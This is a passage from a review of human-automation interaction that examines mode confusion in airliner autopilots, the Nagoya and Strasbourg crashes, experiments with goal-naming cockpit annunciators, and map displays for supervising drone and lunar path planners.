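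In a 1992 study by Sarter and Woods, pilots reported being surprised by mode transitions they hadn't commanded, both when the aircraft reached a target and when the automation stepped in to protect the aircraft. Feary and colleagues cite the same study as finding that 67% of Airbus A320 pilots agreed with a statement about surprises and 40% agreed with one about modes they didn't understand. Those figures may come from a later study, since the 1992 paper's abstract describes Boeing-style controls.

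In a larger survey, Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation questioned 1,268 pilots of highly automated aircraft in the Asia-Pacific region, and 61% agreed that some things about the automation took them by surprise. The Flight Safety Foundation published the survey in the same issue of its journal as Wiener's *Transition to Glass* (1999).

A pilot could agree with such a statement after one harmless surprise in a year of flying. In a 1997 survey of 203 pilots at a major US airline, McCrobie and others asked about specific surprises, such as slowing down too early, unpredictable speed targets and failure to meet altitude limits. The most common had happened at least occasionally to 78% of the pilots. The survey also found that 73% used VNAV in climb, but only 20% in descent and 5% on approach. Sherry and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to controllers' instructions, which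 often don't fit a flight plan entered in advance, so these figures are weak evidence that pilots avoid VNAV because it confuses them.

Incident reports show what happens when a surprise has consequences. Vakil, Vaneck and Midkiff searched the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots can report problems with some protection from penalties. Their keywords returned 300 reports from 1990 to 1994, and they classed 184 as mode awareness problems. Of these, 62.7% involved the aircraft's vertical path or speed. Feary and colleagues list the causes:

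- mistakes in entering data (46%)
- failures, such as faulty hardware or errors in the database (34%)
- not detecting or anticipating a mode change (20%)
- insufficient knowledge of the automation (18%)
- poor coordination between the pilots (14%).

The figures add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the incidents had more than one cause. Only a fifth of the 184 incidents involved a missed or unexpected mode change, so most were not silent transitions like the one in Vakil's simulator. The share that concerned the vertical path may be too high, because air traffic control radar measures altitude very precisely, which gives pilots more reason to report an error in altitude than one in position.

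Reports can also understate mode confusion. A safety analysis quoted by MITRE, a US research organisation, identified lack of mode awareness in only 6% of reports, and suggested that people find it hard to report something they weren't aware of. Boeing researchers avoided this problem by measuring detection directly. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that they found pilots missed 30–40% of the changes on the annunciator, although a green box appears briefly around each new label. Many of those changes were presumably routine, so missing them would have done no harm.

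Regulators have known about these problems for decades. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a two-year review of modern flight decks. According to the journalist Learmount, it found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked. An FAA working group returned to the subject in 2013 and concluded that mode confusion errors were still occurring (cited in Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022).

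### Checking the machine against the pilot's beliefs

Test pilots can find mode confusion only in the situations that someone thinks to fly. Around 2000, the computer scientist John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, developed a more systematic check. An analyst writes one model of the machine, with its modes and the events that change them, and a second model, in the same form, of what the user believes about the machine. A program then applies every possible sequence of events to both models and looks for a point where they disagree.

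If $m$ is the machine's state and $u$ the user's belief, each event $e$ changes them together:

$$(m,u) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(\delta_M(m,e),\; \delta_U(u,e)\big)$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the machine's rule for changing state and $\delta_U$ is the user's rule for updating the belief. The program reports a potential mode confusion whenever it reaches a pair in which the machine's behaviour differs from what the user would expect given the belief.

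Sherry and colleagues describe a NASA research autopilot with a wheel that sets the rate of climb. While the aircraft is well below its assigned altitude, turning the wheel changes the rate and leaves the autopilot ready to level off. The aircraft begins to level off when it enters a "capture region" close to that altitude. Turning the wheel there cancels the levelling off, and the aircraft keeps climbing. A pilot who doesn't know about the capture region and believes that the wheel only ever changes the rate would still expect the aircraft to level off.

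| Order of events | What the machine does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the wheel, then enter the capture region | Levels off | Levels off |
| Enter the capture region, then turn the wheel | Climbs past the assigned altitude | Levels off |

The same two events are hazardous in only one order. A pilot could turn the wheel early on a hundred flights and see the belief confirmed every time. The program checks both orders and prints the hazardous one as a counterexample.

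The counterexample also suggests repairs. Designers could make the autopilot ignore the wheel inside the capture region, or let the wheel change the rate without cancelling the levelling off. They could instead teach pilots about the region, which adds a second state to the belief model. But this training works only if the cockpit shows when the aircraft enters the region, because otherwise pilots can't tell which state applies. Degani and Heymann's version of the method checks whether the display gives users enough information to distinguish the machine states that matter for their task.

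A person can check three machine states and one belief on paper, but a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude, according to the Boeing researchers, and its rules also depend on speeds, heights and selected targets. Rosenkrans describes how a team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used two automated methods, model checking and theorem proving, on a simplified model of a regional jet's guidance system. Model checking explores every reachable state, and theorem proving derives properties of the system by logic. Their partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and a lack of feedback about the current mode.

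These methods show that a confusion can happen but not how often it will. An analysis that uses a model of the user's beliefs is also only as good as that model. Pilots learn from different manuals, instructors and colleagues, so a design that passes with one set of beliefs may fail with another.

Vakil and Hansman looked for a way to measure the difficulty of mode changes without modelling anyone's beliefs. They counted the independent paths through the logic of each change, which software engineers call cyclomatic complexity. Switching from following the planned route to flying a selected heading scores 2, and switching from changing flight level to holding an altitude scores 5. They also asked pilots, in a web survey with 93 respondents, which mode changes they found complicated. The changes the pilots named had high scores, and many involved levelling off at a new altitude. This suggests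 that the logic causes at least part of the difficulty, and that a clearer label would not remove all of it.

### Opposite goals at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the crew of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, accidentally engaged go-around mode while approaching Nagoya, Japan. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing. It adds power and raises the nose so that the aircraft climbs away from the runway, but the crew still intended to land.

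According to Vakil, the pilots then pushed the nose down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot's goal was to climb, so it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached, to bring the nose up. For a while the two effects roughly cancelled out and the aircraft kept descending. The approach may have looked recoverable to the pilots, but the tail was moving further out of balance.

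The crew finally gave up on the landing to go around, so their goal now matched the autopilot's. But when they stopped pushing the nose down and moved the elevators to climb, the stabiliser was still set strongly nose-up. The aircraft pitched up sharply, stalled at low altitude and crashed, killing 264 people.

The feedback model of Linegang and colleagues fits this accident closely. Two controllers, the crew and the autopilot, were correcting the same aircraft towards different settings, and each counteracted the other's corrections as errors. Rosenkrans reports that the FAA later named their conflicting actions as a contributing factor.

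The pilots did have some idea which mode was active, though. On the cockpit voice recording that Japanese investigators transcribed, the captain remarks that the first officer has triggered the go-around lever and tells him to disengage it. But they seem not to have understood what the mode was doing to the tail while they fought it, or how to make it stop.

### Not knowing the mode and not knowing its goal

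A clear label can correct a false belief about which mode is active but leave untouched a false belief about what that mode does.

The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992 is an example of the first. Many pilots simplified the stepped approach there by descending at a steady angle of 3.3 degrees. The crew probably meant to do this, but the aircraft was in vertical speed mode, in which nearly the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Only the annunciator text and a decimal point distinguished the two settings. According to Vakil, 3,300 feet per minute was twice the intended rate, but it seems to have been nearly four times that rate, because a 3.3-degree path at a ground speed of 150 knots needs about 880 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground before the crew recognised the problem.

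Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the mistake in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in flight path angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly switched the aircraft to vertical speed mode. Ten of the twelve did not notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. The pilots had selected the right mode themselves moments earlier, which must have made them less inclined to check it.

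Routine reports describe less dramatic cases. In December 2007 the captain of a Boeing 737 reported flying through another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading. The turbulence switched the autopilot from a mode that steers to a selected heading to one that responds to pressure on the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft had turned about 70 degrees off course when the controller intervened.

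The second problem is that pilots may know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does. In February 1990 an A320 was approaching Bangalore in a mode called idle open descent, which keeps the engines at idle and so can't add power to maintain speed. The crew discussed the mode and how to disengage it, but did not do so. The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, 25 below its approach speed, and crashed. Vakil reports the suspicion that the pilots expected the automation to add power to maintain speed, as it would have done in the vertical speed mode they had used shortly before.

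A 757 captain's report from February 2007 shows how a constraint can disappear in the same way. The first officer set an altitude of 6,100 feet and selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft directly to the altitude on the panel. The approach required them to stay above 10,000 feet until they passed a certain waypoint, but this mode ignores such limits. They were at about 9,400 feet, just short of the waypoint, when the captain called for a climb. Nothing in the report suggests that either pilot had mistaken the mode. Boeing's researchers found a related false belief among some VNAV users, who assumed that all its modes take their altitude targets from the flight plan.

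Airlines have tried to improve mode awareness by having pilots call out each change. In 2016 an advisory committee on airline training reviewed this practice in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*. Calling out every change made crews more aware of the modes in trials, but pilots tended to drop the callouts when they were busy, which is when a missed change is most likely to matter. Some airlines therefore required callouts only for unexpected or critical changes. The committee considered callouts less important than understanding a mode's consequences and anticipating the next mode. Sherry and colleagues proposed changing the display so that each VNAV behaviour has its own label, and researchers have tested this idea in a simulator.

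Uncrewed vehicles add a complication because a person may have set the goal long before the vehicle acts on it. In 1999, a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone had an accident while taxiing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and investigators traced it to a speed in the drone's mission plan. A "TAXI" label would have been correct but would not have helped the operator, who needed to see the drone's next target speed.

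Similarly, when a search planner switches from maximising detection to minimising travel, "SEARCH" would be an accurate label both before and after the switch.

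## Cockpit displays that name the current goal

A search planner that alternates between maximising detection and minimising travel could show which of the two it is doing, instead of displaying "SEARCH" throughout. In the 1990s, Feary and colleagues tested this kind of label with airline pilots. They changed the flight mode annunciator, the strip of text that shows which modes are active, so that it named the behaviour the automation was pursuing. They called the new version the Guidance-Flight Mode Annunciator.

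### The same descent on two annunciators

*Methods and apparatus for annunciation of vehicle operational modes*, a Honeywell patent by Sherry and McCrobie, describes the conventional annunciator as three panels, for speed, direction and altitude. Each panel shows a target and the means of reaching it. On the MD-11, the airliner used in the experiment, "340 PITCH" means the aircraft is holding 340 knots by adjusting the angle of its nose. "IDLE 14000" means it is descending to 14,000 feet with the engines idling.

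The guidance annunciator keeps the targets but drops PITCH, and it replaces IDLE with the name of a behaviour. There are eight names in normal operation: climb, climb intermediate level, cruise, descent, early descent, late descent, descent intermediate level and descent overspeed. In a climb the change is slight, since CLB THRUST becomes CLIMB. It matters more in two kinds of descent that use the controls in the same way. (The direction panel reads NAV1 throughout, so the table leaves it out.)

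| Situation | Conventional annunciator | Guidance annunciator |
|---|---|---|
| The descent began late and the aircraft is above its optimum path | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| The path is too steep to follow at the planned speed | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

In a late descent, the software speeds the aircraft up to about 10 knots below its limit to get back to the path as quickly as possible. In an overspeed descent, it holds the path's planned speed until the aircraft meets the path, which flattens out lower down. On the conventional annunciator, the only difference between the two is 15 knots in the speed target. A pilot who doesn't know why the target is 355 knots may be surprised when the aircraft accelerates, and may not realise that it is now more likely to miss an altitude limit at the next waypoint.

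According to Feary and colleagues, the conventional layout dates from aircraft such as the DC-10 and the Boeing 727. Their pilots chose the targets and modes themselves, so designers had no reason to display that choice. Later airliners automated the choice, with 289 rules in the MD-11, but kept the old kind of panel. A pilot has to open a performance page on another screen and watch the path error for a while to tell which descent the aircraft is in.

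Sherry and McCrobie produce the new labels by running a near-identical copy of the guidance software on the same inputs and applying a series of if-then rules to the result. LATE DESCENT appears only when about ten conditions hold, including that all the engines are working and that the aircraft is not in a holding pattern. If engineers changed the guidance software without updating the copy, the display could name a goal that the aircraft was no longer pursuing. A mission planner's display built this way would have the same weakness.

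The names could also be more explicit. "LATE DESCENT" describes a situation, and the pilot still has to know that the goal then is to rejoin the path quickly. Feary and colleagues accept that a few of the labels require a deeper understanding of the system.

### Testing the new annunciator on 27 pilots

The experimenters randomly assigned 27 MD-11 pilots, 25 from Federal Express and two from Swissair, to three groups of nine:

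- **Baseline.** These pilots used the conventional annunciator and had no extra training.
- **Training.** These pilots also used the conventional annunciator. The night before the flight, they spent 1.5 to 2 hours on a laptop course about vertical guidance, which taught them to infer the aircraft's behaviour from the conventional labels.
- **Training and display.** These pilots took the same course, illustrated with the new annunciator, and then flew with it.

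Each pilot flew from Portland, Oregon, to Seattle in a simulator with no motion and no outside view, and kept the automation fully engaged for as long as possible. An experimenter acted as both co-pilot and air traffic controller and stopped the flight at eight fixed points for questions. The displays stayed on during the questions because pilots have them in a real cockpit.

At each stop except the fifth, the pilot filled in a quiz with three questions about the current situation: where the speed target came from, where the altitude target came from and what the aircraft was doing. At all eight stops, the pilot answered the same three questions about the next event. During a level-off at 19,000 feet, for example, the pilot had to predict what the aircraft would do when cleared to climb to 31,000. The pilot then built the next annunciation on a kind of slide rule, moving strips until the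 right words and numbers appeared in its windows.

| Correct answers | Baseline | Training | Training and display | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation, all questions | 74% | 80% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Current situation, behaviour only | 68% | 79% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Next situation, all questions | 61% | 77% | 83% | 0.01 |
| Building the next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% | 0.03 |

These percentages come from the raw scores in the paper's appendix. Some percentages in the main text are wrong. It divides the current-situation scores by eight stops instead of seven, and it gives the baseline group 79% for the next situation when the raw score was 14.67 out of 24. The p-values come from analyses of variance, which test whether the three averages differ by more than chance would explain.

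The error rate for identifying the aircraft's current behaviour was 32% in the baseline group and 5% in the display group, but the question was easier for the display group. The answer sheet used the same behaviour names as the new annunciator, so those pilots could copy the answer from the screen, while the others had to translate PITCH and IDLE first. Feary and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that the slide rule required one label from the display group and two from everyone else.

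The questions about the next altitude target are a better test of understanding, because neither annunciator named the source of that target. The display group got 96% of them right, the training group 79% and the baseline group 64%. The display group had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,022 for the training group and 1,672 for the baseline group. This probably put the display group at a disadvantage, though pilots with fewer hours may have remembered more of their initial training.

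### What the display added to the training

No group used the new annunciator without the course, so the experiment can show only what the display adds for pilots who have just studied vertical guidance. Untrained pilots might have understood CLIMB immediately but been puzzled by LATE DESCENT. Feary and colleagues conclude that pilots need both the training and the display, but to establish that they would have needed a fourth group that used the display without the training.

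Even the comparison between the two trained groups is uncertain. The training group beat the baseline group on every overall measure, but the paper reports that none of these differences was significant. For the next situation, the appendix reports that the display group did significantly better than the training group. These results seem inconsistent. The display group was 1.44 points ahead of the training group, which was 3.89 points ahead of the baseline group, and a standard test on groups of equal size would be unlikely to find only the smaller gap significant.

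The answers at individual stops suggest that a label might help most in the late descent. All nine pilots in each trained group identified the aircraft's behaviour when it levelled off during the climb and again in the early descent, compared with five and six pilots in the baseline group. The course alone was apparently enough at these two stops. In the late descent, eight of the nine display pilots were right, but only four in the training group and five in the baseline group. The conventional annunciator is most ambiguous at this stop, so the pattern makes sense. With nine pilots per group, though, the difference between the display and training groups could still be chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.13).

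The pilots who used the new annunciator wanted it on all of Federal Express's MD-11s, with an average rating of 1.56 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement. But several were uncomfortable about losing PITCH and THRUST. One pointed out that controlling speed with the nose can cause the tail to strike the ground, so a pilot needs to know when the aircraft is controlling speed that way. Feary and colleagues thought this information would be easy to restore, and they include a two-line design with the behaviour on top and the controls and the source of each target underneath.

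The experiment measured what pilots could say about the automation. The experimenters also watched whether each pilot kept to a 250-knot speed limit, but the paper reports no results for this, so it offers no direct evidence that anyone flew better.

The annunciator that Feary and colleagues tested showed only the current behaviour. A later version, in Sherry and McCrobie's patent, adds a second set of fields for the next behaviour and its targets, which might help pilots with prediction too. In the patent's example, a flight plan requires the aircraft to cross a waypoint at or below 14,000 feet. Controllers then clear it to 33,000 feet, and the pilot sets the new altitude but forgets to delete the old limit. The aircraft levels off at 14,000 feet, to the pilot's surprise. With the extra fields, the display would show CLIMB as the current behaviour and CLIMB INTERMEDIATE LEVEL as the next,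 while there was still time to delete the limit.

### One button for each behaviour

Even with a better label, one button can still start any of six behaviours during a descent. Sherry and colleagues also proposed changing the controls so that each input device starts only one behaviour and each behaviour has its own display.

The second rule also forbids giving one behaviour several names. On the Boeing 757, the annunciator shows one pair of labels when the autopilot flies a climb and a different pair when the vertical navigation function flies the same climb. Pilots must learn both pairs, and may reasonably assume the aircraft is doing two different things.

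Sherry and colleagues would satisfy the first rule by separating the choice of targets from the choice of how to reach them. The pilot would push a knob to take the target speed or altitude from the flight plan, or pull it to set a target by hand. A new button, DES PATH, would only catch the optimum path and follow it. If the aircraft was too far from the path, the button would arm this behaviour, and the pilot would use an ordinary descent mode to get closer. Pilots already follow the same procedure to catch the radio beam that guides them to the runway, so they could apply what they know.

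This design makes some goals easier to see by giving the decisions back to the pilot. A pilot who has chosen a fast descent to get back to the path doesn't need a label to explain the speed. The software is also simpler because it no longer needs rules for an aircraft that is off the path. But the pilot has more to do in a busy phase of flight and must make sure the aircraft reaches the path. The switch from armed to active would still happen automatically, so Sherry and colleagues recommend marking it with flashing text and a sound.

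They also suggest a less drastic alternative that keeps the existing button but adds a small screen on it to show what pressing it now would do. Neither version would help aircraft already in service, for which they see training as the only remedy. Their paper proposes the redesign but reports no test of it with pilots.

### Drawing the path from the side

Sherry and colleagues note that cockpits did not display the path that vertical navigation follows. Cockpits did have a map of the horizontal route, and Vakil built an equivalent for height, the vertical situation display, which shows the flight from the side. His prototype showed the programmed path, the current and anticipated modes, where a mode would change, and what would follow.

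In Vakil's study, airline pilots flew seven scenarios based on known mode problems, including a failure of the landing beam's transmitter, an aircraft that did not level off at its assigned altitude, and an unexpected climb during an approach. Depending on the scenario, he measured how quickly the pilots reacted or how far they strayed from the correct altitude. He also rated how well they understood what had happened.

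The display produced a statistically significant improvement in some types of scenario, but made no measurable difference where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly. Across the scenarios, pilots understood the situation better with the display, and Vakil saw no case where it worsened performance.

The prototype combined a drawing with information about modes, so these results can't show the effect of each separately. The two do seem to give the pilot different information. In both a late descent and an overspeed descent, a side view would show the aircraft above its path, and the pilot might need the label to know whether the software was returning the aircraft to the path quickly or waiting. But a label can't show how far above the path the aircraft is, or whether it will get back before the next waypoint.

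A display that names the current goal helps only if the pilot looks at it. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator study, most pilots missed a mode change they had no reason to expect. A clearer name for the new mode would have helped only those who checked it.

### Conditions for leaving a mode

Designers are now advised to show more than the guidance annunciator did. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives fourteen rules of thumb for displays that people share with automated systems. One is that a display should convey the current mode, how the automation works in that mode, the mode's goals and the conditions under which the automation will switch modes.

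The guidance annunciator shows the mode, and a trained pilot can infer the goal from it, but the annunciator does not show the conditions for leaving that goal. Sherry and McCrobie's extra fields show the next behaviour but not what would trigger it. For an aircraft following its path at 340 knots, with the typical threshold of 20 knots, a display that met the whole rule might read "PATH DESCENT: holds path up to 360 knots, then holds speed". A pilot who saw the speed reach 355 knots in a tailwind would know that the aircraft was about to leave the path.

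Jalaeian and colleagues drew their rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice, after a group of eight practitioners and then a group of thirteen had used them. This process can show that designers find the rules usable, but not that displays built from them reduce mode confusion. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation.

### Why a label can't express a mixture

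Labels suit vertical navigation because it has a small, fixed set of behaviours, each with a clear order of priorities, such as path before speed. Someone who has learned that order can recognise it from a two-word label.

A planner that adds up weighted quantities has no such order, because it will give up some of one goal for enough of another. Suppose the reconnaissance planner from the two-route example displayed "PRIORITY: SAVE FUEL". That label would be fair whether the planner deducted nothing for each minute in enemy sensor range or 0.1 point. Now suppose it has to choose between two new routes that photograph the same targets:

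| | Route D | Route E |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 60% | 70% |
| Time in enemy sensor range | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Deduction with no weight on exposure | **6** | 7 |
| Deduction with 0.1 point per minute | 8 | **7.5** |

The planner takes route D in the first case and route E in the second, although the label is the same. Adding more labels would soon stop helping, because five quantities, each weighted "none", "low" or "high", give 243 combinations, and each level still covers a range of numbers.

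The airliner's labels also cover a mixture of goals. Airlines give the flight computer a cost index, a number that sets how much saving time counts against saving fuel when it plans a flight's speeds. Feary and colleagues set it to 200 for the Federal Express pilots and 80 for the Swissair pilots, but the annunciator used the same eight names for both. The label shows which rule is choosing the speed, but the pilot has to look elsewhere for the trade-off between time and fuel.

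Jalaeian and colleagues similarly recommend numbers, icons and categories for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that stay on the screen for complex and uncertain ones. They also suggest showing how the automation currently ranks its goals relative to the alternatives. A mission planner could do this with a bar for each weight, which would at least distinguish an exposure weight of zero from one of 0.1. The supervisor would still have to work out what that difference meant for the route in front of her.

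## Maps that draw what the planner seeks and avoids

Bars for the planner's weights would show a supervisor how much a minute of exposure counts, but not where on her map the exposure happens. Linegang and colleagues designed a map that shows these locations, to remedy the mismatch between the supervisor's goals and the planner's. They used ecological interface design, which begins with an analysis of the work itself rather than with what experts ask to see.

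### Starting from the work

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in the early 1990s to make industrial plants safer to run. The approach is called "ecological" because the display is supposed to follow the structure of the environment in which people work. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reviews its later use by drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers.

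Designers set out the structure in an abstraction hierarchy, which runs from a system's purposes down to the state and position of its parts. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes its five levels. The right-hand column below comes mostly from *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms* (Fuchs, Borst and colleagues), which analyses a survey by four drones.

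| Level | What it describes | In the drone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Surveying an area |
| Abstract function | The principles that govern the work | Coverage of the ground by the sensors |
| Generalised function | Processes and flows of information | The joint plan: which drone goes where, and when |
| Physical function | What the components can do | Remaining range, weather conditions |
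| Physical form | The state and position of the components | Battery level, wind speed and direction |

For any item, the level above shows why it matters and the level below shows how it is achieved. For example, a gap in coverage may occur because a headwind has cut one drone's range, leaving it unable to reach a waypoint. An ecological display draws these links so that an operator can follow them in either direction.

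The hierarchy describes the work without assuming who or what will do it, so it can include things the supervisor seldom thinks about and things the planner ignores.

### Two boundaries on one map

The map came out of the MiDAS project. According to the US Navy's project record, *Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems (MiDAS)* (2005), the company Aptima proposed an interface that would use the automation uncrewed vehicles already had.

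Intelligence, secrecy and vehicle safety are the three competing purposes of a reconnaissance mission, and they sit at the top of the MiDAS hierarchy. The map represents intelligence with the targets, and secrecy and vehicle safety with a boundary each.

The blue boundary encloses the areas where the enemy could detect a vehicle. It combines the reach and lines of sight of enemy sensors with light, weather and physical barriers. The red boundary encloses the areas where a vehicle could be damaged or lost. It combines enemy weapons, dangerous weather and the limits of the vehicle's range.

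An operator can split the boundary of a red area into its parts to see why the area is red. In Linegang and colleagues' example, the parts are several enemy threat zones in the centre of the map, bad weather at the bottom left, and range margins at the bottom and top left. They suggest that a further step might let the operator examine the risk from a particular threat and adjust the planner's sensitivity to it.

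The map shows separate boundaries for detection and loss of the aircraft because a supervisor may treat them differently. She might first tell the planner to cross neither, then decide during the mission that she would accept detection but not loss. A planner that doesn't distinguish between the two boundaries will keep avoiding blue areas that no longer matter to her. With both boundaries on the screen, she can at least see what the detour is avoiding.

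### Routes A and B on the map

On a MiDAS map, route A would run through the blue area for 10 minutes and route B would go around it. The supervisor never told the planner about secrecy, but she would see the problem before approving the route. With an ordinary map, she would have to work out the sensor coverage from the positions of the sensors, the terrain and the light.

The map might also show a drawback of route B, which burns 80% of the fuel and so may pass close to a range margin, part of the red boundary. But a boundary can show fuel only as a limit, and the planner penalises every percentage point burned, however much is left in the tank. The map would therefore show only part of the pre-programmed goal of saving fuel, because a boundary can't show the resulting preference for short routes.

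The map would not reveal the weights, since it looks the same for every exposure weight that leads the planner to route A. It could even mislead the supervisor, because a line on a map looks like a boundary that shouldn't be crossed. She may assume that the planner tries to avoid the blue area and crossed it for a good reason, even though exposure has no effect on its choice.

Linegang and colleagues expect a display built from the full hierarchy to make operators aware of the goals that influence the automation. It will do so only if the planner uses the same information as the display. The hierarchy describes the mission, so it shows what a planner should take into account, and someone still has to check whether this planner does. Basing the display on the mission also has an advantage, because the blue boundary would appear on the map even if the planner's designers had forgotten about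 secrecy.

### The Navy experts' verdict

Linegang and colleagues showed their designs to several groups of experts, and some features drew heavy criticism from one group and high praise from another. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive but pointed out notable problems with the interface. Those who knew it less well noticed the same problems and also objected to some of the underlying ideas, such as grouping information from traditionally separate categories. The 2006 paper reports no controlled experiment, so these opinions were the only evidence for the map at that point.

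Linegang and colleagues used their own model to interpret the operators' criticisms. If operators think least about the planner's pre-programmed goals, they should be most critical of the parts of the display that concern those goals. The designers therefore planned to fix the usability problems but wait to judge the features meant for the operator's new role.

This reasoning makes it hard for the display to fail. Praise for a feature would count in its favour, and harsh criticism would fit the model's prediction for features that operators need but don't yet appreciate. The model also predicts that experts will criticise those features more than the ones for explicit goals, and this could turn out to be false. Checking it would require sorting the features beforehand and counting the criticisms of each, but the paper doesn't give such a count.

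The split between the groups fits the model fairly well, since the experts who had used the software should better understand what it needs. But they may also have been more invested in the programme, or more used to how it presents things. The objection to grouping might also be right, because a storm and a missile battery look alike inside the red boundary until the operator splits it, although the planner may treat them very differently.

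Cook and Smallman also found good reason not to let experts' preferences settle the design. But then experts' praise should count no more than their criticism, which leaves only performance to judge a display by. Experimenters could ask one group of supervisors to approve or reject plans with the boundaries shown, and another group to do so without them. Some of the plans would break a goal that the supervisors held but hadn't entered. If both groups approved the same number of these plans, the map would have failed.

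The 2006 paper includes no such test, but the Navy continued to pursue the idea. AFCEA, a military electronics association, reported that COSMIC, a later Navy programme for coordinating several uncrewed vehicles, built on MiDAS. Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich also used a user-centred process to develop their fighter cockpit interface.

### Colouring the ground by cost

A map can also be based on the planner's formula. Marquez and Cummings built one for astronauts walking on the Moon (*Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, 2008). For their experiment, they used the terrain around Cone Crater, where the Apollo 14 crew had replanned a moonwalk with only a paper map, lost track of where they were and gave up on reaching the rim.

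Their software divides the terrain into a grid and calculates the lowest possible cost of getting from each cell to the destination:

$$V(x) = \min_{y}\,\big[\,c(x,y) + V(y)\,\big], \qquad V(\text{destination}) = 0$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the cost of stepping from cell $x$ to a neighbouring cell $y$, according to the planner's objective function. Obstacles get a very high cost. The calculation starts at the destination and works outwards. Cells with the same $V$ get the same colour, and Marquez and Cummings call the result "levels of equal cost".

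A map like this contains the weights, although it doesn't list them. Suppose routes A and B separate after the aircraft has burned 20% of its fuel. From there, route A uses another 40% and includes 10 minutes in sensor range, while route B uses another 60% with no exposure. If these are the only two routes and the planner deducts 1 point per 10% of fuel and $w$ points per minute of exposure, the cost at the fork is the smaller of $4 + 10w$ and 6.

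| Exposure weight | Cost by route A | Cost by route B | Cost that sets the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | **4** |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | **5** |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | **6** |

A supervisor who knew the fuel weight and could read the colour scale precisely could tell $w = 0$ from $w = 0.1$. She couldn't tell 0.2 from 0.5, because at either value the lowest-cost way to finish would avoid the sensors, so its cost wouldn't depend on $w$. Drawing the blue boundary over the colours might give her a quicker check. If $w$ were zero, the colours would continue across the boundary as if it weren't there.

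### Two experiments with cost maps

Marquez and Cummings randomly divided 27 people, mostly graduate students, into three groups. One group had an ordinary contour map, another had the cost map, and the third had contours drawn over the cost map. Everyone had five minutes per attempt to find the least-cost path between two points through a marked area.

The costs depended on sunlight, because poor contrast makes the lunar surface hard to read. In the simpler formula, the cost depended on the height of the sun relative to the slope. The harder one multiplied this by a term for the direction of travel:

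$$\text{Sun Score} = (\cos 2\theta + 2)(\cos 2\varphi + 2)$$

where $\theta$ is the horizontal angle between the sun and the walker's direction, and $\varphi$ is the sun's elevation minus the slope. Walking straight towards the sun makes the first bracket 3 and walking across the light makes it 1, so the same ground can cost three times as much in one direction as in another. Few people have any intuition for a rule like that, which is why Marquez and Cummings chose it.

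The type of map made no significant difference to the cost of the chosen path, the overall time taken or the number of questions people answered correctly afterwards. The one interaction suggested that the cost map sped up work on the harder problem relative to the easier one, but follow-up comparisons within each group found no significant differences. Some participants said they hadn't relied on the cost map because they didn't know exactly how to use it. Marquez and Cummings acknowledge that more training or more participants might have changed the result.

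The amount of automation mattered much more. Each person first drew two paths by hand, then made two more by choosing one waypoint and letting the software fill in the rest.

| | Drawn by hand | Filled in by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost, simpler formula | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Average excess cost, harder formula | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Average time | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Correct answers, out of four | 3.19 | 2.33 |

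Marquez and Cummings conclude that automation improved the paths at the expense of situation awareness. The improvement in the paths is too large to doubt. The loss of awareness is less certain, because everyone used the software second and the two conditions had different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, tested the same three maps on 34 people using four formulas: distance, walking time, energy used, and energy combined with sunlight. They then repeated the test with two of the formulas after warning participants that the software's cost models had become inaccurate. The type of map again had no overall effect. Participants said in the debriefing that they had generally looked for a short path whichever map they had.

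The cost map may have helped in one case. When people repeated the walking-time problem with inaccurate costs, those with the cost map improved on their earlier attempt (p = 0.005), as did those with the combined map (p = 0.02). The contour group's change was not significant (p = 0.18), but a significant change in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differed. The repeated problem also used the same start and finish on a rotated map, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

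Cummings and colleagues thought that a graph below the map had more influence than the map itself. The graph compared the cost of the current path with that of the previous one. In one of their examples, a small change to a path altered its walking time by 26%, while a larger change under another formula altered the cost by only 2.6%. People worked longest on walking time, where the graph changed most, but the cost of their paths was still 26% above the best possible. On the most complex formula, it was only 6.5% above.

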